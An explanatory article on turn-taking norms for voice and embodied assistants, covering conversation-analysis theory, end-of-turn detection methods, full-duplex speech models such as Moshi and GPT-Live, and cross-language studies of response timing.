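# Timing, silence, interruption and unprompted speech as behaviour norms for voice and embodied assistants

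## What is turn-taking, and why do assistants need norms for it?

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation share the right to speak. Usually one person talks at a time, and the speaker changes often, with little silence or overlap. Voice assistants and talking robots have to take turns too, so many times a minute they must decide whether to speak, wait, make a small sound of acknowledgement or stop. People judge these decisions by norms, which are expectations about proper conduct. They seldom spell these norms out, but they notice at once when somebody breaks one.

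Suppose Marta is baking, with an assistant on the kitchen counter. She says, "Add flour to the shopping list, and", then pauses for a second to look in the cupboard. The assistant replies that flour is on the list, just as she says "eggs". She talks over it ("no, wait, eggs too") and it falls silent. Next she asks how long the dough should rest. The assistant is silent for three seconds, long enough for her to wonder whether it heard, then gives a long answer about yeast and room temperature. Marta murmurs "mhm" while kneading, and the assistant stops mid-sentence. Ten minutes later, when nobody is talking, it announces that her car insurance runs out on Friday.

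A *turn* is a stretch of talk by one speaker, and it ends when another speaker takes over. The *floor* is the right to be the one speaking. Marta still had the floor when she looked in the cupboard, so her silence was a *mid-turn pause*, a silence inside a turn whose speaker has not given up the floor. The three seconds after her question about the dough were a *gap*, the silence between one speaker's turn and the next speaker's. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) points out that pauses and gaps overlap in length, so the duration of a silence does not show whether the speaker has yielded. A better clue is the *possible completion point*, a place where a listener could hear the turn as finished, so that someone else may start. Marta reaches one at the end of "Add flour to the shopping list", then continues past it by saying "and".

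*Overlap* means two people speaking at once, whether or not anyone minds. *Interruption* means starting to speak during another's turn in order to take the floor. When a user interrupts an assistant that is speaking, engineers call it a *barge-in*, as with Marta's "no, wait". Her "mhm" was a *backchannel*, a short listener sound that shows attention without claiming the floor, and the assistant wrongly stopped for it.

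The remaining terms belong to the machine's side. *End-of-turn detection* is the system's judgement that the user has finished and a reply may start; it went wrong at the cupboard. A *full-duplex model* is a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time, with no separate component deciding whose turn it is. *Proactive speech* is speech the assistant starts without a request at that moment, like the news about the insurance. And the *take-over rate* is the share of test clips in which the assistant takes the turn. Whether a high rate is good depends on the test. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a common set of such clips, *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that a low rate is better where the user merely pauses or where a backchannel would do, and a high rate is better where the user has finished or is interrupting. (An assistant that jumped into every silence would get full marks for noticing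 that users had finished, and none for waiting.)

### The 1974 model

Most research on turn-taking still builds on Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's 1974 paper, *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. The three had founded conversation analysis, whose practitioners record talk that would have happened anyway, transcribe it with silences timed to tenths of a second, and study how each turn shows what its speaker made of the one before. They pay close attention to deviant cases because, when somebody departs from a pattern and the others complain, apologise or start again, the reaction is evidence that the pattern is a norm and not just a habit.

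In the model, speakers build turns out of units, each of which can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Units matter because listeners can predict, while one is still under way, roughly what it will take to finish it. The transcripts support this: next speakers start straight after one-word turns without waiting to see whether a sentence will follow, and their starts cluster at possible completion points instead of spreading evenly through the turn. The model doesn't specify how listeners make the prediction, though intonation clearly plays a part along with grammar.

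Getting a turn entitles a speaker to one unit. At its first possible completion point, an ordered set of rules applies:

- Rule 1a: if the current speaker has already chosen the next speaker, for instance by putting a question to someone by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else has.
- Rule 1b: if the current speaker has chosen nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
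- Rule 1c: if nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, but need not.
- Rule 2: if the current speaker does go on, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next possible completion point, and so on until somebody else takes over.

The order of the rules keeps two people from having a claim to the same turn, which could happen if a speaker chose one person while someone else chose herself. It also puts everybody under time pressure, which keeps gaps short. A speaker who wants to pick her successor has to do so before the completion point, because from there on anyone may start speaking. Somebody who wants to start has to do it right there, because otherwise the current speaker may carry on. Since speakers change only at completion points, overlap mostly doesn't occur during the rest of the turn. The overlap that remains comes from two people trying to start first, or from a speaker who stretches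 the last syllable or adds a "please" when the turn already sounded complete. It tends to be brief because it falls just where the current speaker was about to stop.

The meaning of a silence depends on where it falls in this scheme. A silence inside an unfinished unit is a pause, which others should at first leave unfilled. A silence after a possible completion is a gap, which people try to keep short. If nobody chooses to speak, the gap can become what Sacks and colleagues call a lapse. When a question is addressed to a particular person, listeners attribute the silence after it to that person. Marta's question had selected the assistant under rule 1a and obliged it to answer, so the three seconds of silence were attributable to the assistant.

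Silences can also change category after the fact. If Marta had said "Add flour to the shopping list", stopped for a second, and then added "and eggs", the silence would have begun as a gap and ended as a pause. *Talking Turns* (2025), which tests how well speech models handle turn-taking, labels a silence in its recordings as a pause if the same speaker resumes and a gap if the other one starts. That works well enough on a finished recording, but an assistant can't use it in the middle of a silence, because the label depends on what happens next, and partly on what the assistant itself does.

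The model has limits that matter to anyone programming it. It describes ordinary conversation, and its authors expected debates, interviews and ceremonies to work differently. They had supporting reports from a few languages besides English and left the wider question to evidence (later researchers have measured gaps between turns in many languages). The rules specify no durations, and many of them only say that a speaker may start or continue but need not. An assistant that reads out an insurance reminder during a lapse is doing what rule 1b allows any party to the conversation to do, but the rules do not settle whether a machine counts as a party.

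*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) explains that the 1974 rules are norms that people enforce and negotiate, not statistical regularities or instructions for a computer to execute. It therefore distinguishes the *turn-taking system*, the shared practices of the people talking, from the *turn-taking model*, the mechanism that determines when an agent speaks. A model trained on recordings can estimate how likely a change of speaker is at each instant, and may seem well-mannered, without using the norm that explains the pattern. In the paper's French recordings of visitors with a museum robot and of people at home with ChatGPT's voice mode, the humans compensated for this. They adjusted their own talk because anything they said might trigger the machine, and sometimes held side conversations through gestures that it could not detect.

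### Timing as an alignment target

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as they should. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) call the specification of desired behaviour the *alignment target*. They distinguish norms, which are expectations tied to a context and a role, from values, which are broad priorities that hold across situations, and from morals, which carry stronger obligation and blame. Timing is mostly a matter of norms. Answering after two seconds can be rude, cold or just right, depending on who is asking and what they ask, though nobody would consider it immoral.

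When Dönmez and Falenska labelled 281 alignment papers by target, the most common label was "underspecified". Those papers all dealt with text, but the same problem applies to speech. "Natural turn-taking" is not yet a target, because it doesn't specify what the assistant should do while Marta looks in the cupboard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment makes sense only relative to a specified target that someone could in principle test. It also distinguishes deciding what the target ought to be from finding out what people want. The two are easy to confuse when the target concerns timing. Recordings that show how long people wait before they answer each other don't establish that an assistant should wait just as long.

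*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning a general-purpose assistant with the norms of an assistant's role rather than an individual's preferences. This is one way to set norms for timing, and it fits rather well, since people expect different pacing from a tutor, a counsellor and an emergency dispatcher. But developers still have to choose which norms to apply, because those of different roles conflict. The evaluation protocol in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) counts an assistant's interruption as valid once the user's intent is clear enough for a complete reply, or when a factual or language error needs correcting at once. That seems sensible for someone practising a foreign language, but participants using the virtual-reality counsellor in *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) complained that it started talking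 while they paused to think. One said, "I got cut-off mid sentence multiple times." Those interruptions were mistakes, but a counsellor designed to meet the other paper's criteria would sometimes interrupt in the same way deliberately, and the protocol would count those interruptions as valid.

These choices affect who gets heard. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 people who stutter, and 25 of them said that voice assistants cut them off "always" or "often". Of the 57 who had experienced this at all, 44 said the system had taken a pause or block for the end of their speech. One wrote of a smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." Another compared it to the people who keep trying to speak for them. The sample was small, mostly under forty, and recruited through social media, clinics and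 word of mouth, so the figures are rough, but there is little doubt about the cause. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024), in *You have interrupted me again!*, report a similar problem for people with dementia, who pause longer and more often. Assistants interrupt them to the point where the interaction fails.

Timing may also affect how much users say, although the evidence for this is thinner. In *Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 50 people discussed career and relationship troubles with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot varied its pauses to fit what the user had just written, and for the rest it kept one pace. Users in the varied-pause group disclosed more about their emotions, though their messages were only marginally longer. In the career conversations, they rated the quality of listening at 5.74 out of 7, against 5.05 in the other group. The difference was not significant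 in the relationship conversations, and some people found the chatbot slow. The study used typed chat, and a pause may well feel different in spoken conversation.

### Timing faults and norm choices

When an assistant speaks at a bad moment, one of two things may have happened. In a *timing fault*, the system misjudged the state of the conversation, typically by taking the user to have finished when she had not. In a *norm choice*, it judged correctly but still spoke, or stayed silent, because its developers wanted it to. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the behaviour would go away if the assistant could detect the end of a turn perfectly. Marta's assistant would no longer talk across the eggs, but it would still bring up the car insurance. The three-second gap could be a fault or a choice, since a slow server and a deliberate pause meant to seem thoughtful sound the same to her.

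The distinction matters because a better detector can fix a fault but not a norm that users dislike. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) shows that voice models that understand a request early don't always speak early. Two of the models it tested, Ultravox and GPT-Realtime, each took the turn in 96.0% of cases, but Ultravox interrupted users 47.9% of the time and GPT-Realtime 13.5%. A third, Grok, called a software tool before the user had finished 41.6% of the time, yet interrupted in only 25.5% of cases. It could start work on the request silently and hold back its reply. Once a system can do that, someone has to decide separately when it should speak.

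In practice, the line between a fault and a norm choice blurs, because every detector makes mistakes and someone has to decide how many of each kind to accept. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures this tradeoff in a simulation using recorded Turkish speech. To cut into no more than 10% of mid-turn pauses, a simple silence timer had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. A language model fine-tuned to score whether the words sounded finished shortened that wait by about a tenth of a second. Relaxing the limit saved far more time. On speakers new to the model, the wait fell from 1.29 seconds at a 10% limit to 0.87 seconds at 20%. Each cut-off is still a fault, but setting the limit is a norm choice about whether users would rather wait or be cut off. At these settings, changing the limit affects the delay more than using the better detector does.

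The same is true of whose speech developers use for tuning. Lea and colleagues explain that developers have mostly optimised end-of-turn detectors on people who do not stutter, and for the quickest possible reply. When the team retuned a consumer system's detector on stuttered speech, it cut people off 79.1% less often. Presumably nobody had set out to interrupt people who stutter, but faults that repeatedly affect the same people result from a choice, even if no one thought of it as one at the time.

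*TurnBench* (2026) finds that a barge-in and a backchannel, such as Marta's "mhm", are indistinguishable when they begin. A system that stops at the first sound will therefore stop for many backchannels, and one of OpenAI's detection modes reacted to nearly half of those in the test. Systems that waited about a second told the two apart much better, but they kept talking for that second over users who did want them to stop. So the assistant that broke off its answer about yeast may have had a poor detector, or its developers may have decided that it should always yield at once. If a separate component decides when to stop, the developers can check its settings to find out which explanation is right. A full-duplex model has no such component, so they would have to infer the answer from its behaviour over many conversations.

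## How does a voice assistant decide when to speak?

For most of their history, voice assistants have relied on a separate component to detect when the user has finished speaking and it is time to respond. The earliest kind measures silence. Later kinds predict the end of a turn from the user's words or the sound of their voice. In the newest systems, the speech model does this itself.

### The silence timer

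A program called a voice activity detector labels each instant of incoming sound as speech or not speech. When the speech stops, a timer starts. If the timer reaches a set limit before the speech resumes, the system treats the turn as over. Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022) puts the usual limit at 700 to 1,000 milliseconds, while people tend to answer each other within about 200 milliseconds. *Real-time and Continuous Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (Inoue, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives one or two seconds as typical of systems in practical use.

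To use invented numbers, suppose an assistant replies after 0.7 seconds of silence, and a speaker pauses three times in a turn. If each pause has a 10% chance of outlasting the timer, the assistant cuts her off in about 27% of such turns (1 − 0.9³). With a 1.5-second timer, if each pause has only a 2% chance of lasting that long, the risk falls to about 6%, but every reply comes 0.8 seconds later, including replies to questions that contained no pause.

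Over a whole conversation the risks add up. In ten such turns, the chance of at least one cut-off is 96% with the short timer and 45% with the long one, and the long one costs eight seconds of extra waiting. (These sums treat the pauses as independent, which they aren't, since some people produce many long pauses and others hardly any.)

Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) point out in *Voice Activity Projection* that pauses within a speaker's turn are often longer than gaps between speakers, so an assistant that waits for a fixed length of silence must either interrupt people or respond slowly. Stanford HAI describes an example in which Amazon's Alexa asked someone which historical person they would love to meet. The person thought aloud ("Hmm… historical person… maybe, uh") and had nearly finished saying "Martin Luther King Junior" when Alexa moved on to a random thought about history class. Presumably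 the timer had run out during one of the pauses, and Alexa had already begun producing its reply.

After the timer runs out, the user still has to wait for the assistant to produce a reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the original ChatGPT Voice ran three models in a row: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. This process could not properly begin until the user's turn was over. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model to handle sound, which made it faster and kept details of tone that a transcript loses. But it still waited for a silence-based detector, which a brief pause or background noise could trigger.

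### Predicting the end from words

Anyone listening to Marta would have known from the word "and" that more was coming. Ekstedt and Skantze (2020), in *TurnGPT*, adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to use this kind of clue. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Ekstedt and Skantze added a token for each of the two speakers and began each turn in their training dialogues with the speaker's token. The model could then predict a change of speaker the same way it predicts a word. The speaker tokens should get a fair amount of probability after "add flour to the shopping list", but hardly any if "and" follows.

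Recordings show where speakers changed, but not where they could have changed and didn't. A full set of possible completion points includes both. People can mark the missing points by hand, but this takes a lot of labour. If speakers change more often at clear completion points than at doubtful ones, though, the probability of a change can be used instead to estimate how finished a turn sounds. This estimate also comes in degrees, which seems closer to how people experience completion than a yes or no.

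The TurnGPT paper gives a short invented dialogue as an example. One person says "yesterday we met in the park", the other asks "okay when will you meet again", and the first answers "tomorrow". An older kind of neural network, which the researchers trained for comparison, gave a fairly high probability of a turn ending after "yesterday" and a somewhat high one after "tomorrow". Out of context, the two words look about equally complete. TurnGPT distinguished between them, and its estimate after "tomorrow" dropped considerably when the researchers hid the question. On transcripts of spontaneous speech, TurnGPT was 82% accurate, averaged over places where the speaker changed and places where the speaker stayed the same, compared with 75% for the older network.

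TurnGPT can also predict how much of a turn remains. People often answer within about 200 milliseconds, but they take 600 to 1,500 milliseconds to react to a cue and produce a response, so they must start preparing before the other person has stopped. Ekstedt and Skantze imitated this by having the model write 1,000 possible continuations of an unfinished turn and counting the tokens in each before the speaker changed. In the invented dialogue, the predicted remainder got shorter and varied less as the real end approached. An assistant could use such a forecast to prepare its reply early, though the researchers left that for later work.

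TurnGPT's obvious weakness is that it works only from the words. In a transcript, "tomorrow" looks the same whether it is a complete answer or the start of "tomorrow I'm at the dentist, but Friday's fine", and a listener tells them apart by the voice. The training data were also tidier than real talk, because the researchers removed isolated backchannels from the spoken dialogues and ignored overlap when ordering the turns.

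### Predicting the end from sound

Ekstedt and Skantze's Voice Activity Projection (VAP) model works directly on the audio of both speakers and predicts who will be speaking during the next two seconds. It divides that time into four bins of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds, which get longer because speech further ahead is harder to predict. In each bin, each person is either speaking or silent. This gives eight yes-or-no values and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible futures, and the model assigns a probability to each.

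Suppose both parties are silent at the moment of the forecast, or that Marta is in the middle of a story. Three of the 256 futures might look like this, with 1 for speaking and 0 for silent:

| What happens next | Marta's four bins | The assistant's four bins |
|---|---|---|
| Marta resumes after a pause | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| The assistant takes the turn | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| The assistant says "mhm" and Marta carries on | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |

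The model has to forecast the bins together. An earlier design predicted each bin separately, so a probability of one half in every bin could mean either that one of the two people would keep talking or that both would start and stop at random. Forecasting the bins jointly did not improve predictions of who would speak after a silence, but it improved predictions of upcoming speaker changes and, even more, of backchannels, which depend on what both people do. Training needs no human labels, because the recording shows what happened next.

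To turn the forecast into a decision, a developer adds up the probabilities of the futures that amount to the same event. If the futures in which only the assistant is speaking towards the end of the window are together more probable than those in which only Marta is, the silence is probably a gap and the assistant may start. If Marta makes a sound while the assistant is talking, the developer can instead compare the futures in which she soon falls silent with those in which she keeps going. If she is more likely to fall silent, the sound was probably an "mhm" and the assistant can keep talking. Otherwise, it should probably yield. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) still obtains its turn-taking events by adding up probabilities in this way.

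Inoue and colleagues use a simpler summary. For each speaker, they add up the predicted activity over the next 600 milliseconds and rescale the two totals into a pair of probabilities, then do the same for the period from 600 milliseconds to two seconds. They tested this on Japanese travel-agency conversations. For every shared silence longer than a quarter of a second, they averaged each person's near-term probability across the silence and predicted that the person with the higher average would speak next. This was right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A live assistant has a harder job because it can't average over the whole silence, since its own reply would end it.

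Speed was less of an obstacle. When the main part of the model considered the past 20 seconds of sound, each update took 274 milliseconds, far too long for a model that updates 50 times a second. With one second of sound, each update took under 15 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model was no less accurate. Evidently, much of the information it needs is in the last second or so of the voice. Ekstedt and Skantze (2022), in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?*, altered recordings to find out what VAP models were using. The models had learned to use several aspects of prosody (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech) without anyone pointing these out.

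A voice assistant can use both words and sound to decide when to speak. Stanford HAI describes a system by Stanford researchers Li, Paranjape and Manning that combines GPT-2 with a model of the speaker's voice and continuously estimates how many seconds remain until it can speak. This is more useful than only deciding whether to speak now, because it gives the system time to prepare.

All of these methods require the developer to choose a probability threshold instead of a number of seconds. Ekstedt and Skantze chose the threshold at which TurnGPT scored best on a measure that gives equal weight to falsely detecting the end of a turn and missing a real one. That's a reasonable way to compare models, but somebody who hates being cut off might prefer a different threshold. *RESPOND* (2026) adds that the predictive models largely fall short on interruption, overlap and backchannels, where there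 may be no silence to classify.

### Moshi and the end of the separate detector

A detector, however good, is a small model making a decision on behalf of a much larger one. The large model writes the reply, and could probably tell that "Add flour to the shopping list, and" is unfinished, but it receives the user's words only after the detector has ruled that they are over. A full-duplex model does away with this division of labour. (Usage varies: *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full duplex as something a system does rather than one way of building it, and also counts systems in which a separate controller decides when to speak.)

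Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, was the first full-duplex language model that could hold a spoken conversation in real time. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) credits an earlier system, dGSLM, with modelling the two sides of a conversation as separate streams of sound, but dGSLM couldn't run live or draw on a text model's knowledge. Moshi advances three streams together in steps of 80 milliseconds: the user's sound, its own sound, and the text of its own words. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that a large network takes in all three streams and predicts the next bit of text, then a smaller network predicts the matching sound. A spoken word lasts for several steps, so most of the text stream is padding.

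Moshi predicts its own audio 80 milliseconds at a time, and that audio can be silence. No component detects when the user has finished speaking. While the user is talking, silence is the most likely prediction, and speech becomes more likely at the end of a question. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that developers can still force Moshi to reply by inserting the marker that ends the padding in its text stream.

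Because Moshi does not divide conversation into turns, it can also learn from overlapping speech. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that such speech makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time. A turn-based system has to cut it up or discard it, but Moshi could train on telephone conversations with each person on a separate channel and all the overlap left in. Moshi also does not have to wait for a timer, so its delay is about 200 milliseconds in practice, compared with several seconds for a typical chain of separate models.

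Even so, Moshi took over the turn in 98% of clips where the user had only paused, according to *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *Voice Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a model can listen while talking, yield and backchannel and still not manage turn-taking reliably. Much depends on the conversations used to train it. The model in *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) replied sooner but handled pauses worse when its training included fast-paced telephone conversations.

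Talking and listening at once also causes a kind of error that older systems could not make, in which a mistake in timing spoils what the assistant says. A language model is built to extend one sequence, so its designers must choose how to feed in the user's speech while it talks. Moshi merges the user's sound with its own output at each step. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that keeps the user's speech in a separate memory, which the model consults as it talks. Merging gave better answers to questions. But if the merged model failed to stop when the user interrupted, it mixed up the user's words with its own and could carry on incoherently. The version with the separate memory mostly avoided this.

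### Slices of time instead of turns

In *Interaction Models* (May 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines describes a third way of feeding in the user's speech. The model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output, slices the company calls micro-turns. The blogger Goedecke explains that a language model can't literally read and write at the same moment, but switching this quickly comes close enough. While the user is speaking, the model mostly outputs silence.

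Dividing input into fixed slices of time gives the model timing information that it lacks in a turn-based system. In a turn-based system, the detector measures how long the user has been quiet, makes its decision, and passes on a recording or transcript of what she said. The reply model gets no information about how long she hesitated, and it receives no input while it is speaking. With fixed slices, silence is also input. When Marta takes one second to go to the cupboard, the model receives the word "and" followed by five slices of silence, along with the rest of the conversation so far, including how long she paused the last time. When she and the model speak at once, a slice of her speech appears next to a slice of the model's own. Because all slices are the same length, the sequence also records how much time has passed.

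This lets users give instructions about timing that a detector could not carry out. Thinking Machines' examples include reminding the user to breathe in and out every four seconds and correcting the speaker each time they slip into another language. The model also takes in video, so it can count push-ups aloud. A system that waits for the end of a spoken turn would acknowledge the request and then stay silent, because no further speech would trigger it. Other companies' models stayed silent or gave wrong answers on such tasks, though Thinking Machines chose the tasks to show what its own design can do.

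The company expects hand-built detectors to lose out as models improve generally, because the detectors are much less intelligent than the models they control. That may well be right, but slicing has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues note that alternating input and output roughly doubles the length of the sequence and fills it with silent chunks. Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions need careful management, that a poor connection badly degrades the experience, and that its larger models are still too slow to serve this way.

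OpenAI launched GPT-Live, its own full-duplex model, in ChatGPT in July 2026. The model can choose many times a second between speaking, listening, pausing, interrupting and calling a software tool, and a user can ask it to keep quiet and just listen. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the company took the turn detector out of the audio path, the route sound takes between user and model. Everything else, such as searches and record-keeping, runs separately so it can't delay the sound.

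Other delays could stall the sound too. When a conversation outgrows the model's memory, the system has to condense the earlier part, which takes time. To avoid a pause, a second copy of the model loads the condensed version while the first keeps talking, and then takes over. If a packet of audio arrives late, the software that carries the sound stretches the audio slightly to cover the gap and speeds it up afterwards.

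In September, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model interrupted learners at Speak, a language-tutoring company, almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a customer's early evaluation in a product announcement, but silence timers work worst for people like these learners, who pause to search for a foreign word. Other developers are moving in the same direction. NVIDIA (2026) released a voice model called Nemotron 3 VoiceChat in March, and in November *An LLM Is All You Need* showed how to adapt an ordinary text model to full-duplex conversation without much data.

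### Filling the wait for a slower model

A model that must produce sound every fraction of a second has little time to reason. Thinking Machines and OpenAI therefore both pair the voice model with a slower one that reasons, searches and uses tools in the background. Thinking Machines' voice model sends the background model the whole conversation rather than just a question. GPT-Live used GPT-5.5 as its background model at launch, and outside developers can now choose which model to use.

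Delegation brings back the gap that full duplex had removed. If Marta asks something that needs a search, the voice model can respond at once but doesn't have the answer yet, and by the rules of conversation the assistant has to account for the silence. OpenAI tries to keep the silence short by starting the background model and loading the conversation when the session begins. But Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

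The assistant needs something to say during the remaining wait. Go and colleagues trained a version of Moshi to begin its answer with words that don't depend on the missing facts. When the model reaches a sentence that needs outside information, it emits a special marker that sends the request to a background model. It then speaks the opening words, and the software inserts the result into its stream in time for the rest of the sentence. Retrieval took 1.1 seconds on average, about as long as a short opening phrase. However, the model used filler in 96% of test scenarios, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. A phrase like "let me have a look" is polite once, but would probably annoy users if repeated with every request.

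*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a more informative way to fill the time. While the main model reasons, a lighter one tells the user selected parts of its progress. This cut the unfilled silence substantially and kept most of the benefit of the reasoning. The paper doesn't compare the method with generic filler or test it in live conversation, so it isn't clear that people prefer progress updates to "one moment" or silence. OpenAI advertises that GPT-Live-1 can work in the background without narrating every step.

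The assistant then has to bring the result into a conversation that may have moved on. By the time the search is done, Marta might be telling her son to keep away from the oven. Thinking Machines' model is supposed to introduce results at a moment that suits what the user is doing, instead of abruptly changing the subject. No end-of-turn detector could make that judgement, because it depends on how much the answer matters and whether she still wants it.

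### Why the servers rebuild the turns

GPT-Live's conversations have no built-in turns, but much of the software around it depends on them. The ChatGPT app displays separate messages from the user and the assistant, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also work on such messages (other safeguards act while the model is still speaking). So a server divides the continuous, sometimes overlapping speech into messages.

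Uberti and Malkani describe a server that uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor as the sound comes in. The newest message stays provisional, and its wording, timing and speaker can change as more speech arrives. Once somebody has held the floor long enough, the server makes the message final. If the assistant murmurs "mm hmm" while the user is talking, that usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a substantial interjection often should. The app shows the provisional version because it can correct the display later, while the analytics systems wait for the final one.

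Choosing when to commit involves the same tradeoff as the silence timer. A server that commits too early breaks the record into fragments, and one that waits too long delays the transcript and whatever depends on it. Here, though, a mistake damages the record rather than the conversation. The transcript is therefore a poor guide to the assistant's conversational behaviour, and checking how often it talked over people or murmured at the wrong moment requires the audio.

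The version OpenAI released to developers in September also offers turn detection, so that they can keep building software around explicit turn boundaries.

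## How much does conversational timing differ between languages and cultures?

Wherever researchers have timed conversation, people take turns in much the same way and usually answer a question in under a second. In recordings, the average time before an answer differs by up to half a second between languages, and sometimes by nearly as much between two kinds of conversation in the same language. Anthropologists and linguists have described communities where everyone talks at once, or where long silences between turns are normal, but recordings do not support the most dramatic of these accounts.

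### Ten languages compared

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested these accounts on ten languages, from Japanese and English to the languages of small indigenous communities. They filmed informal conversations, picked out the yes/no questions, and measured the response time from the end of each question to the start of the reply. The time is negative when the reply starts before the question has ended.

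Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, explain that the researchers also counted an audible breath before speech or a visible response, such as a nod, as the start of a reply. If Marta asks her son whether he has washed his hands, and he nods as soon as she finishes but says "yes" half a second later, his response time is zero.

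The mean over the whole sample was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review of how signers learn to take turns. The most common response time was zero. Levinson and Torreira list the mean for each language:

| Language | Mean response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
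| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

The medians differ less between languages than the means do. *Speaker-change offsets*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, quotes the study's medians as zero for English, Japanese, Tzeltal and Yélî Dnye, and 300 milliseconds for Danish, Lao and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom. English and Japanese have the same median even though the English mean is 229 milliseconds higher. That difference must come from answers far from the middle, probably in large part from slow English ones.

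Four things sped up replies in every language. People responded sooner when they answered the question than when they said something else, such as that they didn't know. They were also quicker to confirm than to disconfirm, so a "no" tends to come later than a "yes" in both Danish and Japanese, though the timing of a "no" may differ between the two. Responses that included a nod or another visible sign came sooner than purely spoken ones, and people replied faster when the questioner was looking at them.

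In each of the ten languages, response times cluster around a single peak between 0 and 200 milliseconds, which is good evidence that speakers of all ten aim for a prompt reply without much overlap. Stivers and colleagues describe the remaining differences as "quantitative only". They attribute them to a local sense of how long a delay should be, which they link to the general pace of life, though that link is closer to a conjecture than a finding. Language family doesn't explain the differences, since Dutch and Danish are both Germanic but their mean response times are 360 milliseconds apart.

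A developer could not conclude from the study that one response time will suit everybody. Each language's mean lies within about 250 milliseconds of the average for all of them, but that range is half a second wide, and the average itself is only about 200 milliseconds.

### Why listeners have to predict

Even in Danish, the average reply comes so soon after a question that the speaker must have started planning it before the question ended. Planning a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, and *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* (Levinson, 2023) puts a whole sentence at well over a second. TurnGPT's forecasts are based on this habit of preparing early. Levinson and Torreira conclude that people can prepare early only by predicting how the turn will go.

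Listeners often need only a few words to do this. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who may need to hear little more than "What can" from the barista to know that it is time to order. The listener has to work out early what kind of action the turn performs, such as a request or an offer, and roughly what it is about.

Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, doubted that people time their turns so precisely. In their recordings of Dutch, English and Swedish, 41 to 45% of speaker changes came after a silence of more than 200 milliseconds. They thought a gap that long might give the next speaker time simply to react to the silence, or to the other person's intonation just before it.

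Levinson and Torreira reply by adding up how long each step takes. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, because consonants such as *p* and *t* can contain silences nearly that long. Starting to say a single prepared vowel takes another 200 milliseconds, or 350 if the speaker has to choose between two prepared responses. A reply that involved even this simple choice would start about 550 milliseconds after the other person stopped, but 70 to 82% of the speaker changes in Heldner and Edlund's recordings happened within 500. Most replies therefore can't be reactions to silence, though some may be. Intonation is harder to rule out as a cue, and Levinson and Torreira accept that listeners use it.

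They also cite more direct evidence from an experiment that recorded people's brain activity as they listened to turns from real conversations and pressed a button when they expected each turn to end. When the wording was easy to predict, signs that the listener was preparing to respond appeared about halfway through the turn, some 1,200 milliseconds before it ended.

If replies depend on prediction, it makes sense that timing is similar in languages with very different grammars and sounds. Levinson adds that signers' most common response time is also around 200 milliseconds. But communities may still differ in how often they reply this quickly.

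### The Antiguan village and the silent Finn

Gardner and Mushin (2015), in *Expanded transition spaces*, report that Jack Sidnell found the same basic organisation in Caribbean English creole conversations as in American and British talk. Sidnell's 2001 study tested whether the preference for one speaker at a time is a local custom, as the anthropologist Karl Reisman's 1974 essay on a village in Antigua would suggest. Reisman described conversations in which several people talked at once and did not treat a new voice as a signal to stop. Sidnell concluded that no empirical study "provides evidence that humans do conversation in a fundamentally different way".

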